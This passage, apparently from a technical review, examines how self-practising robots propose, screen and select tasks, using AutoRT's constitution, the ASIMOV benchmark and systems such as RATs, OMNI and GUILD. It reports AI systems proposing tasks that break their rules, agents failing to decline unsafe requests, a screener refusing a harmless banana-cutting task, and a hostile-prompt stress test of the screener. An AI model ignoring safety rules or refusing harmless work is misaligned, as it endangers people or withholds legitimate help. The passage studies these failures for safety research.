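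Other errors persist no matter how many times the system asks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times each on 2,876 visual questions, and no model answered 461 of them (16%) correctly in any run. GPT-6 Astra, added later, scored highest on 11 of the benchmark's 21 visual abilities but scored below another model on colour perception. A newer model may therefore avoid some of these shared errors without being better at everything a robot needs to notice.

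**Another view** can show what the first image doesn't. A camera above the mug would show the coffee, and one on the far side of the box would show the hand. The system then has to match objects across the views. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) warns that its vision model's labels can drift between looks, so a "mug" may later be labeled a "cup" and appear to be a different object. That system requires its agent to take a fresh look before declaring a task finished. A screening step could require the same before a task begins, though the model could still misread the new image.

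Models may also be poor at searching the images they already have. *An Exam for Active Observers* tests models on tasks that require working through an image piece by piece, such as counting separate regions. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, solved 10.6%, while people averaged 96.1%. Stronger models have appeared since, and the puzzles don't resemble a kitchen counter, but the gap is wide enough to doubt that extra views can substitute for asking about a specific hazard.

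**Touching or moving** an object is a better test of some properties than others. A robot can lift a box a few millimetres, measure its weight and put it down if it is too heavy. It can check whether the drawer handle is within reach without touching it, by locating the handle with a depth camera and running ordinary motion-planning software. A conventional program could therefore have caught CogVLM's microwave error.

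There is less evidence on whether a foundation model can make good use of what the arm senses. In *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations*, Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata (2025) gave GPT-4V the joint angles and gripper position along with the images. Its descriptions became more accurate about the direction of movement and which bin the robot had put an object in, but in the door-opening task it was no better at recognising the object or the action. The test used only 22 simulated recordings and didn't involve judging weight.

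Touch is a poor way to check for hot coffee. Most grippers have no temperature sensor, and a nudge could cause the spill the check was meant to prevent. A safer rule would be to assume that any open container is full and hot until a view from above shows otherwise. The robot would lose some harmless practice with empty mugs, but it would no longer depend on the coffee appearing in the first model's output.

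## Screening proposals for feasibility and safety

Even with an accurate description of the scene, a proposer can suggest tasks that the robot can't do or that would endanger people nearby. To prevent this, AutoRT gave the language model the robot constitution both when the model proposed tasks and when it screened them.

Ahn and colleagues took the idea of written rules from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. They put their rules in prompts and did not train the model on them, so they could change the robots' limits by editing a few lines of text. However, nothing forced the model to follow the rules.

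### AutoRT's constitution

The constitution has nine rules in four groups:

| Group | Rules |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Do not injure a human being. Protect your own existence, unless this conflicts with the rule against injury. Obey people, unless this conflicts with either of those rules. |
| Safety | Do not attempt tasks involving humans, animals or living things. Do not touch sharp objects. Do not touch electrical objects. |
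| Embodiment | Do not lift anything heavier than a book. Do not attempt tasks that need two arms. |
| Guidance | Follow the human command, if there is one. |

The foundational rules adapt the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let a human come to harm. Ahn and colleagues dropped the inaction clause because their robots could do only a limited range of things and they didn't want to bias the model towards inaction.

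AutoRT's developers also swapped the order of Asimov's other two laws, putting self-preservation above obedience. Under Asimov's order, a robot would have to carry out a command that might wreck it. The developers thought that, for the moment, their robots needed more protection from people's requests than people needed from the robots.

The safety and embodiment rules are more concrete than a general rule against injuring people. A language model can tell from the words "open a bottle" that the task needs two hands, but it would need to know much more about the situation to predict whether a task might injure someone.

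Even the concrete rules leave gaps. The paper's main text mentions a rule against handling fragile objects, but the printed constitution doesn't contain one. The foundational rules rank obeying orders below human safety and the robot's own safety, but no rule specifies what the robot should do if someone orders it to sort the knives.

The model also applied the rules loosely. Given a command to clean up a mess, the proposer suggested unplugging a cable from electronics, despite the rule against electrical objects. In its own examples for the screener, the team labeled watering a plant as acceptable, though a plant is a living thing, and did the same for putting beans into a coffee grinder, though grinders are usually electrical. A person who read only the constitution would have trouble predicting exactly what the robots would try.

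### A second call to the language model

The proposer's tasks sometimes violated its instructions, so AutoRT used a second language-model pass to screen each list. The model had to assign each task to scripted picking, RT-2 or teleoperation, or reject it and give a reason. In the worked examples, "Pick up tea bag" goes to scripted picking and "close drawer" goes to RT-2. The model rejects "peel the banana" because it needs two arms, and "pick door" because a door is too heavy.

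The model could also reword a task to suit the policy. "Grab the teddy bear" becomes "pick teddy bear", the form the scripted routine expects. But rewording can go wrong. In one test with the rules removed, the model changed a proposal to pick up scissors and mimic cutting to "pick scissors and knock".

The system had already drawn a policy for the episode, so it kept only the tasks that matched that policy. In one published example, the policy was teleoperation and the proposer suggested five tasks. The screener assigned two to teleoperation and two to RT-2, and rejected one that needed two arms. The system then dropped the RT-2 tasks, although the screener had not rejected them, and chose at random between the two teleoperation tasks.

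The screener's reasons make its decisions easier for people to check. But the proposer's prompt didn't include them, so the proposer couldn't use them to adjust later proposals and might suggest a similar task at the next desk after a rejection.

### What screening caught in ordinary scenes

Ahn and colleagues tested the screener on all 259 tasks that the proposer generated in 64 scenes. They judged 228 of these (88%) to be both safe and feasible, and the other 31 to be unsuitable. Screening rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, a recall of 55%. Of the 214 tasks that remained, 200 (93%) were safe and feasible.

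Screening therefore cut the share of unsuitable tasks from 12% to about 6.5%, but it also wrongly rejected some suitable ones. Because the sample included only 31 unsuitable tasks, the true recall could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

Applying the 6.5% to AutoRT's 77,000 episodes does not give a reliable estimate of how many unsafe tasks the robots attempted. "Unsuitable" includes tasks that are merely infeasible, and a one-armed robot that tries to open a bottle may do no harm. All 14 missed tasks were also meant for teleoperation, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to their demand for varied tasks in that mode, and the human operators rejected them during collection. Teleoperation accounted for only 3,060 episodes, fewer than the roughly 5,000 unsafe tasks this calculation would give.

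The test is weaker evidence about the tasks the robots do unassisted. Screening missed none of the unsuitable ones in this sample, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 259 tasks were for scripted picking or RT-2. A rare but serious miss could easily be absent from 64 scenes.

### What screening caught in hazardous scenes

The second test used five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, including sharp objects, lifelike toy animals and people. The team generated about 50 tasks with each of three prompts: a hostile prompt written to elicit harmful or destructive tasks, AutoRT's usual teleoperation prompt without the constitution, and the usual prompt with the constitution. They then compared no screening, screening without the constitution, and screening with it.

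The first table gives the share of tasks that were acceptable after each kind of screening:

| Screening | Hostile prompt | Prompt without constitution | Prompt with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 49 (27%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Without constitution | 11 of 43 (26%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| With constitution | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

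The next table gives screening recall:

| Screening | Hostile prompt | Prompt without constitution | Prompt with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without constitution | 4 of 36 (11%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| With constitution | 34 of 36 (94%) | 35 of 41 (85%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The paper gives the last recall figure as 26 of 39, which doesn't fit the other counts. The proposer generated 15 unsuitable tasks in that condition and 5 remained after screening, so the screener must have rejected 10 of the 15. Both fractions round to 67%. The 26 of 39 is probably a copying error, because the same fraction appears in the row above in the paper's table as the share of acceptable tasks.

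Using the constitution at both stages gave the best overall result, with 25 acceptable tasks (83%). The hostile prompt followed by constitutional screening produced a slightly higher share (87%), but the difference amounts to about one task in 30, and only 13 tasks were acceptable.

Including the rules in the proposer's prompt raised the number of acceptable proposals from 9 of 50 to 35 of 50. The same rules helped the screener catch two-thirds of the 15 unsuitable tasks that remained.

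Without the constitution, a second call rejected acceptable tasks at a higher rate than unsuitable ones, so the acceptable share fell slightly with all three prompts. In a scene with scissors, the screener without the constitution approved using them to open a package. With the constitution, it rejected this task and cited the rule about sharp objects. Both versions of the screening prompt had the same 14 worked examples. Five were rejections, but none of those involved anything sharp or electrical. AutoRT's language model apparently needed an explicit rule to reject such tasks.

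The 94% recall is a poor guide to everyday use. The hostile prompt mostly produced blatant violations, which are easy to match to a rule. A proposer that already has the constitution will tend to avoid such tasks, so the unsuitable ones that remain are harder to recognise. This would explain why recall was 67% when both stages had the rules, and only 55% in ordinary scenes. However, the counts are small, and the two tests used different scenes.

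### Constitutions generated from data

A handwritten constitution covers only the hazards its writers thought of. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried to cover more hazards by generating rules from pictures of dangerous situations. The paper's five authors were all at Google DeepMind, and two had also worked on AutoRT.

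A vision-language model looked at ordinary images of homes and offices and suggested a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a chainsaw to a table. An image generator made the edits. The vision-language model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in each edited scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. For the chainsaw image, it wrote the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

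This method can generate thousands of narrow rules, so the team needed ways to combine and improve them. The best merging method considered the rules one at a time and kept each only if it covered something new and didn't create an ethical conflict. A language model could then amend each rule by generating a situation in which following it would be a mistake. For example, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended version allows for minimising harm.

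Sermanet and colleagues built the first ASIMOV benchmark to compare constitutions. Its validation set contains 2,273 instructions drawn from the edited images, everyday photographs, US hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. A model must decide whether each instruction is undesirable, and its score is the share of human judgments it matches. Many of the generated instructions sound bad even without the picture, so the team added photographs with instructions that can't be judged from the wording alone, such as "Place finger under this".

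They ran the tests in two modes. In normal mode, the model used its ordinary judgment. In the other mode, the prompt told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution strictly. This measured how well the rules would hold up if the model itself had bad values. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Flipped values |
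|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules, not amended | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is the average of the two modes for the longest constitution in this table. The normal-mode column is more relevant to a robot whose model has ordinary values, and the gains there are much smaller. The longest constitution scored only 2.6 points higher than Asimov's laws, and slightly lower than a two-line constitution less than 1/300 as long. One set of generated rules scored lower than no constitution.

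Even the comparison with no constitution slightly favours the rules, because without one the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a written rule. Long, specific constitutions helped most when the model's values were flipped. A model's idea of what is good has little effect on how it applies a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area".

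Length also makes a written constitution harder for people to read and edit, which undermines one of its main attractions. The nearly 300,000-character version is about as long as a short novel, and a system like AutoRT would have to include all of it in the prompt for every scene. Sermanet and colleagues found a better compromise in a 32-rule version of about 12,500 characters, which averaged 82.3%.

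These scores aren't comparable with AutoRT's screening recall, because ASIMOV counts all correct judgments, including decisions to allow harmless instructions. By that measure, AutoRT's screener judged 217 of the 259 ordinary tasks correctly, or 84%, even though it missed nearly half of the unsuitable ones. A screener that accepted everything would have scored 88%. A benchmark for robots in real offices would need to report separately how often a screener accepts unsuitable tasks and how often it rejects suitable ones.

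Rules can also fail when a model misinterprets them. During a live demonstration, the screener did not allow someone to cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues concluded that a constitution isn't enough on its own and that interpreting it requires common sense. They proposed a separate "safety brain" to check instructions before they reached the robot's controls, but they hadn't built the complete system.

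### Checking whether a plan will work

AutoRT screened tasks by their wording. IVE, the 2025 system that generates new arrangements of objects, also checks the planned moves. Its verifier is a second prompt to the same kind of vision-language model. The prompt includes images from two camera angles, the target arrangement, the proposed moves, and recent moves with their results.

IVE's verifier checks the plan in stages. It predicts how the objects will end up, compares this with the target, and checks for moves the gripper can't make or stacks that might topple. It then accepts or rejects the plan, giving a reason for any rejection. Its output can also include a small fix or, when the scene is too cluttered to continue, a recommendation to tidy the whole table. Unlike AutoRT's proposer, IVE's planner receives this feedback.

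The record of recent moves gives the verifier information that a single image can't. For example, if a cup fell off a tray two moves ago, the record is direct evidence that the same placement may fail again.

Lee and colleagues tested IVE without the verifier and found that the robot explored only slightly less widely. Their measures covered new arrangements and the robot's control over them, but not dropped objects, collisions or damage, so the result doesn't show that the verifier is unimportant for safety. The verifier's published instructions focus on stability and feasibility and include no rules about people, blades or electricity.

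RATs, the 2026 system that practises by writing robot programs in simulation, has many more checks. Before an attempt in one of its simulators, the system removes objects the robot can't see or reach, and vetoes kinds of interaction the simulator doesn't support. In one example with five visible objects, the reachability check removed a toilet. The proposer then suggested five tasks, and the system vetoed picking up a cloth.

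After RATs has chosen a task, a vision-language model compares the plan with the starting image. If the model finds that the plan begins by opening a drawer that is already open, for example, the planner has to revise it. An ordinary program then checks the generated code for errors such as calls to functions that don't exist and loops that might never end. This program doesn't use a language model, so the same code always gets the same result.

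The checks in RATs mainly test feasibility, and they can't guarantee success. In the example, the system chose to lift the tissue box and failed in all four attempts. The proposer prompt that Zhang and colleagues published contains no safety rules comparable to AutoRT's. That is reasonable in simulation, where a bad task can't hurt anyone, but using the same prompt on a real robot would require more safeguards.

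### When a safe task becomes an unsafe movement

A task can pass screening and still be dangerous because of how the robot carries it out. Putting a bowl on a plate is harmless in itself, but the arm may knock over a wine bottle on the way.

*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that controls a simulated arm by writing code. People supplied the tasks, and each scene contained an obstacle that the agent was told not to touch. GPT-6 Astra identified the obstacle and restated the rule, but avoided a collision in only about 34% of runs.

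The team then added a check outside the language model. The agent had to give its route as a series of points, and a program tested whether the route crossed a box around the obstacle, allowing for the size of the gripper and anything it was holding. If it did, the agent had to plan another route. A further step chose a side from which to grasp the object without touching anything next to it.

With both additions, the agent avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of runs, and its task success rate rose from 50% to 81.2%. This is strong evidence that repeating a rule to a model can't replace checking the resulting movement. But the check still depends on a vision model to find the obstacle, and it detects only collisions, so it would miss other hazards, such as boiling water in the bowl.

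Newer agents can't be relied on to flag unsafe tasks, either. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) found that none of the frontier agents they tested declined a task or asked for confirmation, even when the scene made an ordinary request unsafe. Screening every task before the robot moves, as AutoRT does, is therefore still useful, although AutoRT's models are long out of date.

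### Protection that does not rely on a model

When Google DeepMind announced AutoRT, it acknowledged that good prompts and self-criticism couldn't guarantee safety. It therefore added conventional safeguards that would work even if the language model approved an unsafe task.

One safeguard limited where each robot could drive. The robots knew the boundaries of their area in advance, but not what objects were in the building. These boundaries were the only part of the system that the team had to change for a new location. If the team drew them correctly, the boundaries kept robots away from places such as stairs, but they couldn't stop an office worker from walking into the area.

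The joint force limit could stop an arm from continuing to push against a person or a cupboard. But it acted only after contact, and a sharp blade can cut with little force, so removing knives beforehand was a better defence against cuts.

A supervisor with a stop button could respond to unforeseen problems, but only if they noticed the danger in time. Stationary robots were easier to supervise, so one person could watch up to eight of them. A supervisor teleoperating one robot would have had less attention for the others.

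An arm that stays at one table is easier to make safe. If a commanded position fell outside the workspace, IVE's software changed it to one inside. PlayWorld also kept its arm within conservative workspace limits, which helped Yin and colleagues leave it unattended for hours. If people stay out of reach and the table holds only harmless objects, even a badly chosen task is unlikely to injure anyone.

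A mobile robot needs limits that change as it moves. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, a system that measures the clear space in four directions before its model chooses a movement. Thea measures again just before the robot sets off, shortens any direct movement that would go too far, and blocks navigation if no direction is safe. The model can't bypass these checks. But they cover only the movement of the robot's base, and the paper lists force limits and safety around people among the unsolved problems.

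## Rules for choosing what to practise next

Screening may leave several acceptable tasks, but a robot can attempt only one at a time. Some systems choose without using the robot's practice history, while others record what it has tried, how well it did, or how much the practice helped. A more detailed record allows a better-informed choice, but it takes more attempts or computing time to build and has more possible sources of error.

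### Drawing at random

AutoRT uses the simplest rule, which is to pick at random from the accepted tasks. This rule needs no record of earlier attempts, so the robots in a large fleet can use it without sharing information.

Choosing among proposed tasks with equal probability gives more practice to skills that appear in more of the tasks. If the proposer lists four ways to move a toy and one way to wipe the table, the robot will move the toy four times out of five on average. A task the robot has done a hundred times is also as likely to be chosen as one it has never attempted. Ahn and colleagues relied on new places, new objects and their prompts for variety, rather than on the rule for choosing tasks.

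### Counting attempts

SOAR kept a count of how often the robot had tried each task. Among the tasks that were possible in the current scene, it chose the one with the highest value of

√( log(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1) )

where *n* is the number of attempts at that task and *N* is the total number of attempts at all the tasks now possible.

Suppose three tasks are possible and the arm has tried them 20 times, 9 times and once. *N* is then 30, and the natural logarithm of 31 is about 3.43.

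| Task | Attempts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the blue block in the bowl | 20 | √(3.43 / 21) | 0.40 |
| Put the lemon in the bowl | 9 | √(3.43 / 10) | 0.59 |
| Move the marker to the left | 1 | √(3.43 / 2) | 1.31 |

Since log(*N* + 1) is the same for every candidate task, it doesn't affect their order. The formula always selects the task with the fewest attempts, so using the attempt count alone would give the same choices.

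The formula comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. The usual solution scores each machine by its average payout plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, so the gambler eventually gives up on a machine that keeps losing. Zhou and colleagues kept only the bonus because they wanted to reduce uncertainty about each task's success rate rather than succeed as often as possible.

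The number of attempts is a rough guide even to uncertainty. SOAR's formula gives the same score to a task the robot has failed twenty times in a row and a task it has completed in ten of twenty attempts. The twenty failures leave little doubt that the first task is beyond the robot for now, but the second task's true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

The rule can therefore waste time on a task the robot can't do. If the marker is out of reach and all three tasks stay available, the next eight attempts will all go to the marker. The robot will then divide its attempts between the marker and the lemon until both reach 20. By that point, 19 of 30 attempts will have gone to the marker. Its share then settles at one in three.

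SOAR's handwritten task lists limited this problem, but they also left few tasks to choose from. Because every task had an opposite, usually only about half of a scene's tasks were possible at once. In the four scenes with just two tasks, any selection rule would usually have led to the same choice, and even the largest scenes had only about three possible tasks at a time. SOAR's results are therefore weak evidence that this rule is better than any other.

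### New, but not too hard

RATs also records how well the robot's skills work. Its proposer lists the objects and skills each candidate task needs, and a formula scores the candidates from those lists. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 50 rounds of play in each of two simulated environments. Each round ran from proposing a task to saving what the system had learned. The system began with only basic functions, such as opening the gripper.

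Whenever a program uses a skill, the system updates that skill's record. The system marks a skill as "verified" once it has at least three uses and a success rate of at least 50%. It hides a skill from later planning if the skill has at least ten uses and a success rate of 20% or less. In one run, the library grew from 6 learned skills after ten rounds to 27 after fifty.

The selection formula multiplies two numbers, the first of which is novelty. For each pairing of an object and a skill in the task, the system calculates 1/√(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of earlier attempts with that pairing, and averages the results. An untried pairing scores 1, and one with eight attempts scores 1/3.

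The second number is 4*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the average estimated success rate of the skills the task needs. It peaks at 1 when *r* is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the skills always fail or always work. Zhang and colleagues call this the competence frontier.

Here are three candidates, each with a single pairing:

| Task | Earlier attempts | *r* | Novelty | 4*r*(1 − *r*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
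| Push the bowl | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Put the sponge in the bowl | 8 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Move the glass to the tray | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

Under SOAR's rule, the robot would practise pushing the bowl, because it has never tried that task. Under RATs, it would practise moving the glass, which is neither the newest task nor the one with a success rate closest to 50%.

RATs uses the Wilson lower bound of the success rate for *r*, rather than the raw rate. This cautious estimate stays low until there is plenty of evidence, so one lucky success doesn't make a skill look reliable. In one example, a lifting skill had worked 5 times out of 12, or 42%, but its lower bound was only 19%.

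When records are short, the cautious estimate also makes the formula favour skills that already work most of the time. A skill that has worked 8 times out of 10 has a lower bound of about 0.49, almost exactly the 50% success rate that the formula is supposed to favour. A skill that has failed every time has a lower bound of 0, so a task that needs only that skill scores 0 however new it is.

To avoid abandoning such tasks too early, the full system can add a bonus for retrying a simplified version of a failed task if the original plan looked plausible. It also penalises tasks that closely resemble recent failures.

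The tissue-box lift that RATs chose and then failed at four times came from this ranking:

| Candidate | *r* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Close the top drawer | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

All four candidates had a novelty of 1, so the skill estimates determined the choice. The robot had successfully closed two drawers in its previous ten tasks, but the system counted this drawer as a new object. The novelty score therefore depends heavily on how the system groups objects and skills. If every drawer counts as new, a robot in a large enough building could close drawers for weeks without its novelty score falling. The four failures led the system to draft a helper function for centring the gripper on an object.

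Zhang and colleagues compared this method with 50 rounds of randomly sampled tasks. They gave the resulting skills to a simpler agent and tested it on new simulated tasks. The agent succeeded 23.2% of the time with no play, 24.7% after random play and 32.3% after play with the RATs proposer. The whole advantage over random play came from the two sets of tests that varied the objects. On the other four sets, the agent averaged 24% with the RATs skills and 25% with those from random play. When the full RATs system used the skills, the overall gap was 6 points and included gains on some of the other tests. Because the comparison changed both the proposals and the scoring, the formula's separate contribution can't be determined from it.

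### Following progress

A success rate near 50% doesn't always mean that practice will help. A gripper may pick up a wet bottle half the time, however much it practises, because the bottle is slippery. RATs would keep giving this task the highest possible frontier score, although the task's novelty would slowly decline.

Rules based on learning progress instead favour tasks on which the agent's chance of success is changing. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tests the agent periodically and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task, one slower to respond than the other. The difference between them measures recent change. For the bottle, both averages stay at 50%, so the difference is zero. If the agent is getting better at opening a drawer, the faster average might be 35% and the slower one 25%, so the drawer gets more practice.

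The system ignores the sign of the difference, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting. It gives more weight to changes at low success rates, where the agent has few successes to learn from.

This rule needs far more data than the others. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting an improvement in success rate from 40% to 50% takes nearly 400 attempts before the change and nearly 400 after it. Each SOAR episode lasted about 20 seconds, so this comparison would take over four hours of continuous movement for one task. A robot could use noisier estimates, but it would then sometimes choose tasks because of apparent improvements that were only luck. The amount of data matters much less in simulation, where the two main OMNI experiments ran for 100 million steps each.

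Learning progress can also be misleading when a robot is close to its first success at a task. For example, a robot that has learned to handle delicate objects may be nearly ready to peel an egg, but until it succeeds once, its measured progress on that task is zero, the same as for a task it will never master.

### Asking a model what is interesting

A robot can also make progress on tasks that aren't worth learning. It could learn to put a fork one centimetre to the left, then two centimetres, improving each time. OMNI adds a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, meaning roughly that they are worthwhile and sufficiently new. The system gives the model a list of tasks the agent already does well, then multiplies the sampling weight of each task the model judges boring by 0.001. A boring task with three times the learning progress of an interesting one would then be over 300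 times less likely to be chosen.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the RATs team) tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, in a grid world called BabyAI, and in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR. These are the median numbers of tasks learned over ten runs:

| Environment | Possible tasks | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress and interest |
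|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 1,128 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | Unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In the first two environments, a task counted as learned at a 20% success rate. In the kitchen, the threshold was 60%.

Random choice did badly because most tasks were too hard. In Crafter, the researchers added 1,023 tasks that the agent was certain to fail and 90 boring ones, mostly repeats such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. The gaps between methods therefore depend partly on how many of these tasks they added. The language model still identified them well, and the agent learned almost as much as with a hand-built filter.

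In the kitchen, GPT-4 also invented the tasks. It received a list of tasks the agent could do and a list of tasks the agent had tried but couldn't do yet, along with a request for interesting and learnable tasks. Nothing in the request discouraged the use of blades. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but had failed to pick up the apple, and GPT-4 first suggested slicing the potato with the knife. This mistake is harmless in a simulator, but AutoRT's constitution would have ruled out the task for a real robot.

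*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a system that writes the code for each task's simulated world. The system keeps an archive of tasks the agent has learned and tasks it has failed. It gives the language model a handful of similar tasks from the archive and prompts it to propose a new one. It then prompts a model to compare the proposal with its closest matches in the archive, and discards the proposal if the model rates it uninteresting. This check takes much less computation than training an agent on the task.

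The record of failures influenced later proposals. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing. After another agent failed to cross rough ground with obstacles, the system suggested an easier course with fewer obstacles. In that run, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check discarded only one.

Faldor and colleagues found that removing either the archive or the judgments of interest reduced the variety of tasks. Both changes also lowered a count of the new tasks the agents had learned. But the count included only tasks that a foundation model judged interesting, so it favoured a system that used the same kind of judgment to choose its tasks. The variety result is better evidence because it is based on how widely the tasks were spread and doesn't depend on a model's judgment. All the experiments used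 simulated robots, mostly an R2-D2 with six possible actions.

A language model learns what counts as interesting from human writing, so it may overlook practice that is dull to read about but useful for a robot. For example, a policy may need two hundred slightly different grasps of a cup, which would bore most people. Jenny Zhang and colleagues also expect any model of interest to develop faults once a system optimises for what it rates as interesting.

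### Ranking tasks by how much they help

None of these rules checks whether practising one task makes the robot better at another. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this directly. It applies when engineers want a robot to do a particular task in a place where they can record very little, such as a customer's kitchen, and must decide what to record elsewhere. GUILD chooses the tasks for data collection, but people or scripted programs provide the demonstrations, so the robot doesn't practise by itself.

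A vision-language model first proposes tasks that seem related to the target. After collecting a few demonstrations of each, the system trains a policy on them and calculates how the policy's error on the target task would change if each demonstration counted slightly more or less in training. A task's utility is the average effect of its demonstrations. The system collects the next batch of demonstrations from the task with the highest utility, then repeats the calculation, because more of the same data may help less.

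Every few rounds, the vision-language model also receives a list of earlier tasks, ranked from most to least helpful. It is prompted to propose new tasks similar to the high-ranked ones without repeating any.

To test the ranking, Dass and colleagues removed it from the prompt and kept the rest of the method. They did this for three simulated target tasks. For each, they also measured how closely the estimated utility of a dataset tracked the success of a policy trained on it, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order and 0 is no relationship:

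| Objects in the target task | Success with ranking | Success without ranking | Correlation of utility with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, butter and tray | 69.6% | 55.3% | 0.78 |
| Bowl, ketchup and drawer | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0.75 |
| Book and caddy | 68.2% | 65.5% | −0.23 |

The ranking clearly helped with only one of the three tasks. For the bowl task, the utility estimates were good, but showing them to the proposer made no difference. For the book task, the estimates didn't track success, although the datasets in that comparison all produced fairly similar success rates.

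Too much feedback can also narrow the proposals. When the model always worked from the ranking, it kept suggesting similar tasks. The researchers therefore had it write some proposals without the ranking, which raised the success rate on the bowl task from 50.7% to 56.9% and made no significant difference on the other two tasks.

Choosing what to collect by utility has stronger support than the ranking in the prompt. On four real-world target tasks, GUILD improved average performance by about 25% over splitting data collection evenly across the vision-language model's proposals. In simulation, it also beat the average result of eight roboticists who planned their own collection, though some of them did better than GUILD on individual tasks.

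GUILD needs a target task, a few demonstrations of it and a lot of computing. Each utility calculation took 10 to 15 minutes on four graphics processors. The utility estimates might be less reliable for a robot practising alone, because it would record many failed attempts, which GUILD's competent demonstrators mostly avoided.

### Adding a cost for risk

Neither SOAR's formula nor RATs' has a term for harm. Both give the same result for a glass and a sponge if the counts and success rates are the same. Learning progress, interest and utility don't measure harm either. RATs' penalty for recent failures comes closest, but a missed grasp may do no damage, while successfully knocking over a bottle can spill liquid across the table.

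The obvious place to add a cost is beside that penalty:

score = novelty × 4*r*(1 − *r*) − *λ* × risk

Here, risk is the estimated chance of harm and *λ* is a weight that people choose. Suppose there is a 10% chance of breaking the glass in the earlier example, a 1% chance of breaking the bowl and no risk with the sponge:

| Task | No risk cost | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the bowl | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
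| Put the sponge in the bowl | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Move the glass to the tray | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The robot still moves the glass with a weight of 1, but pushes the bowl with a weight of 2. It switches at about 1.3, so a small change in a guessed weight can change what the robot does.

This kind of penalty would work badly with SOAR's formula, because the score of a risky task rises while the robot avoids it. The task's count stays at zero as *N* increases. Suppose an untried task carries a fixed penalty of 2 and the robot alternates between two safe tasks. After about 160 attempts, the untried task will have the highest score despite the penalty. RATs' product of novelty and frontier cannot exceed 1, so a large enough penalty would rule out a task permanently, unless the retry bonus outweighed it.

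For serious harm, a fixed limit is safer than a penalty. The system would reject any task whose estimated risk exceeded the limit and apply the selection rule only to the rest. A penalty makes more sense for minor damage, such as a spill that someone can wipe up, where the value of the practice might justify the risk.

None of SOAR, RATs, OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and GUILD includes a penalty for risk, so their results can't show what penalty weight or risk limit would work on a real robot. Reinforcement-learning researchers have long studied such penalties and limits for agents that explore.

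Estimating the risk is harder than changing the formula. AutoRT's screener did not output probabilities. Counting accidents works for frequent spills but not for rare injuries, because even after 300 attempts without an accident, the true risk could be as high as 1% per attempt. For rare and serious harm, the estimate would have to come from people or a model's general knowledge, and a model that failed to detect the coffee in a mug would rate the task as low-risk.

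## How the robot decides whether it succeeded

An engineer who gives a robot one fixed task can build a test for it, such as a switch that closes when a part is fully seated. A task that a model has just proposed has no such test, so the success detector has to work from the instruction and whatever the cameras and joint sensors recorded.

### Judging the last image

SOAR used CogVLM to detect success, with almost the same method it used to check whether a task was possible. In the earlier example, the question was again whether the green block was in the brown bowl, but now "yes" meant the robot had succeeded. CogVLM received only the final frame.

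Zhou and colleagues labelled 546 episodes by hand to check CogVLM's verdicts, which matched the labels 78.87% of the time. CogVLM identified essentially every real success (recall of 1.0), and 63% of the episodes it marked as successes were real successes (precision of 0.63).

The other error rates follow from these figures. If CogVLM missed no successes, all its mistakes were failures that it marked as successes, and these made up 21.13% of the episodes. They were also 37% of everything it marked as a success. Dividing 21.13% by 0.37 gives 57% of episodes marked as successes, and 63% of those, or 36% of all the episodes, truly succeeded. In approximate counts:

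| | Marked as success | Marked as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded | 196 | 0 |
| Really failed | 115 | 235 |

CogVLM therefore accepted about a third of the real failures.

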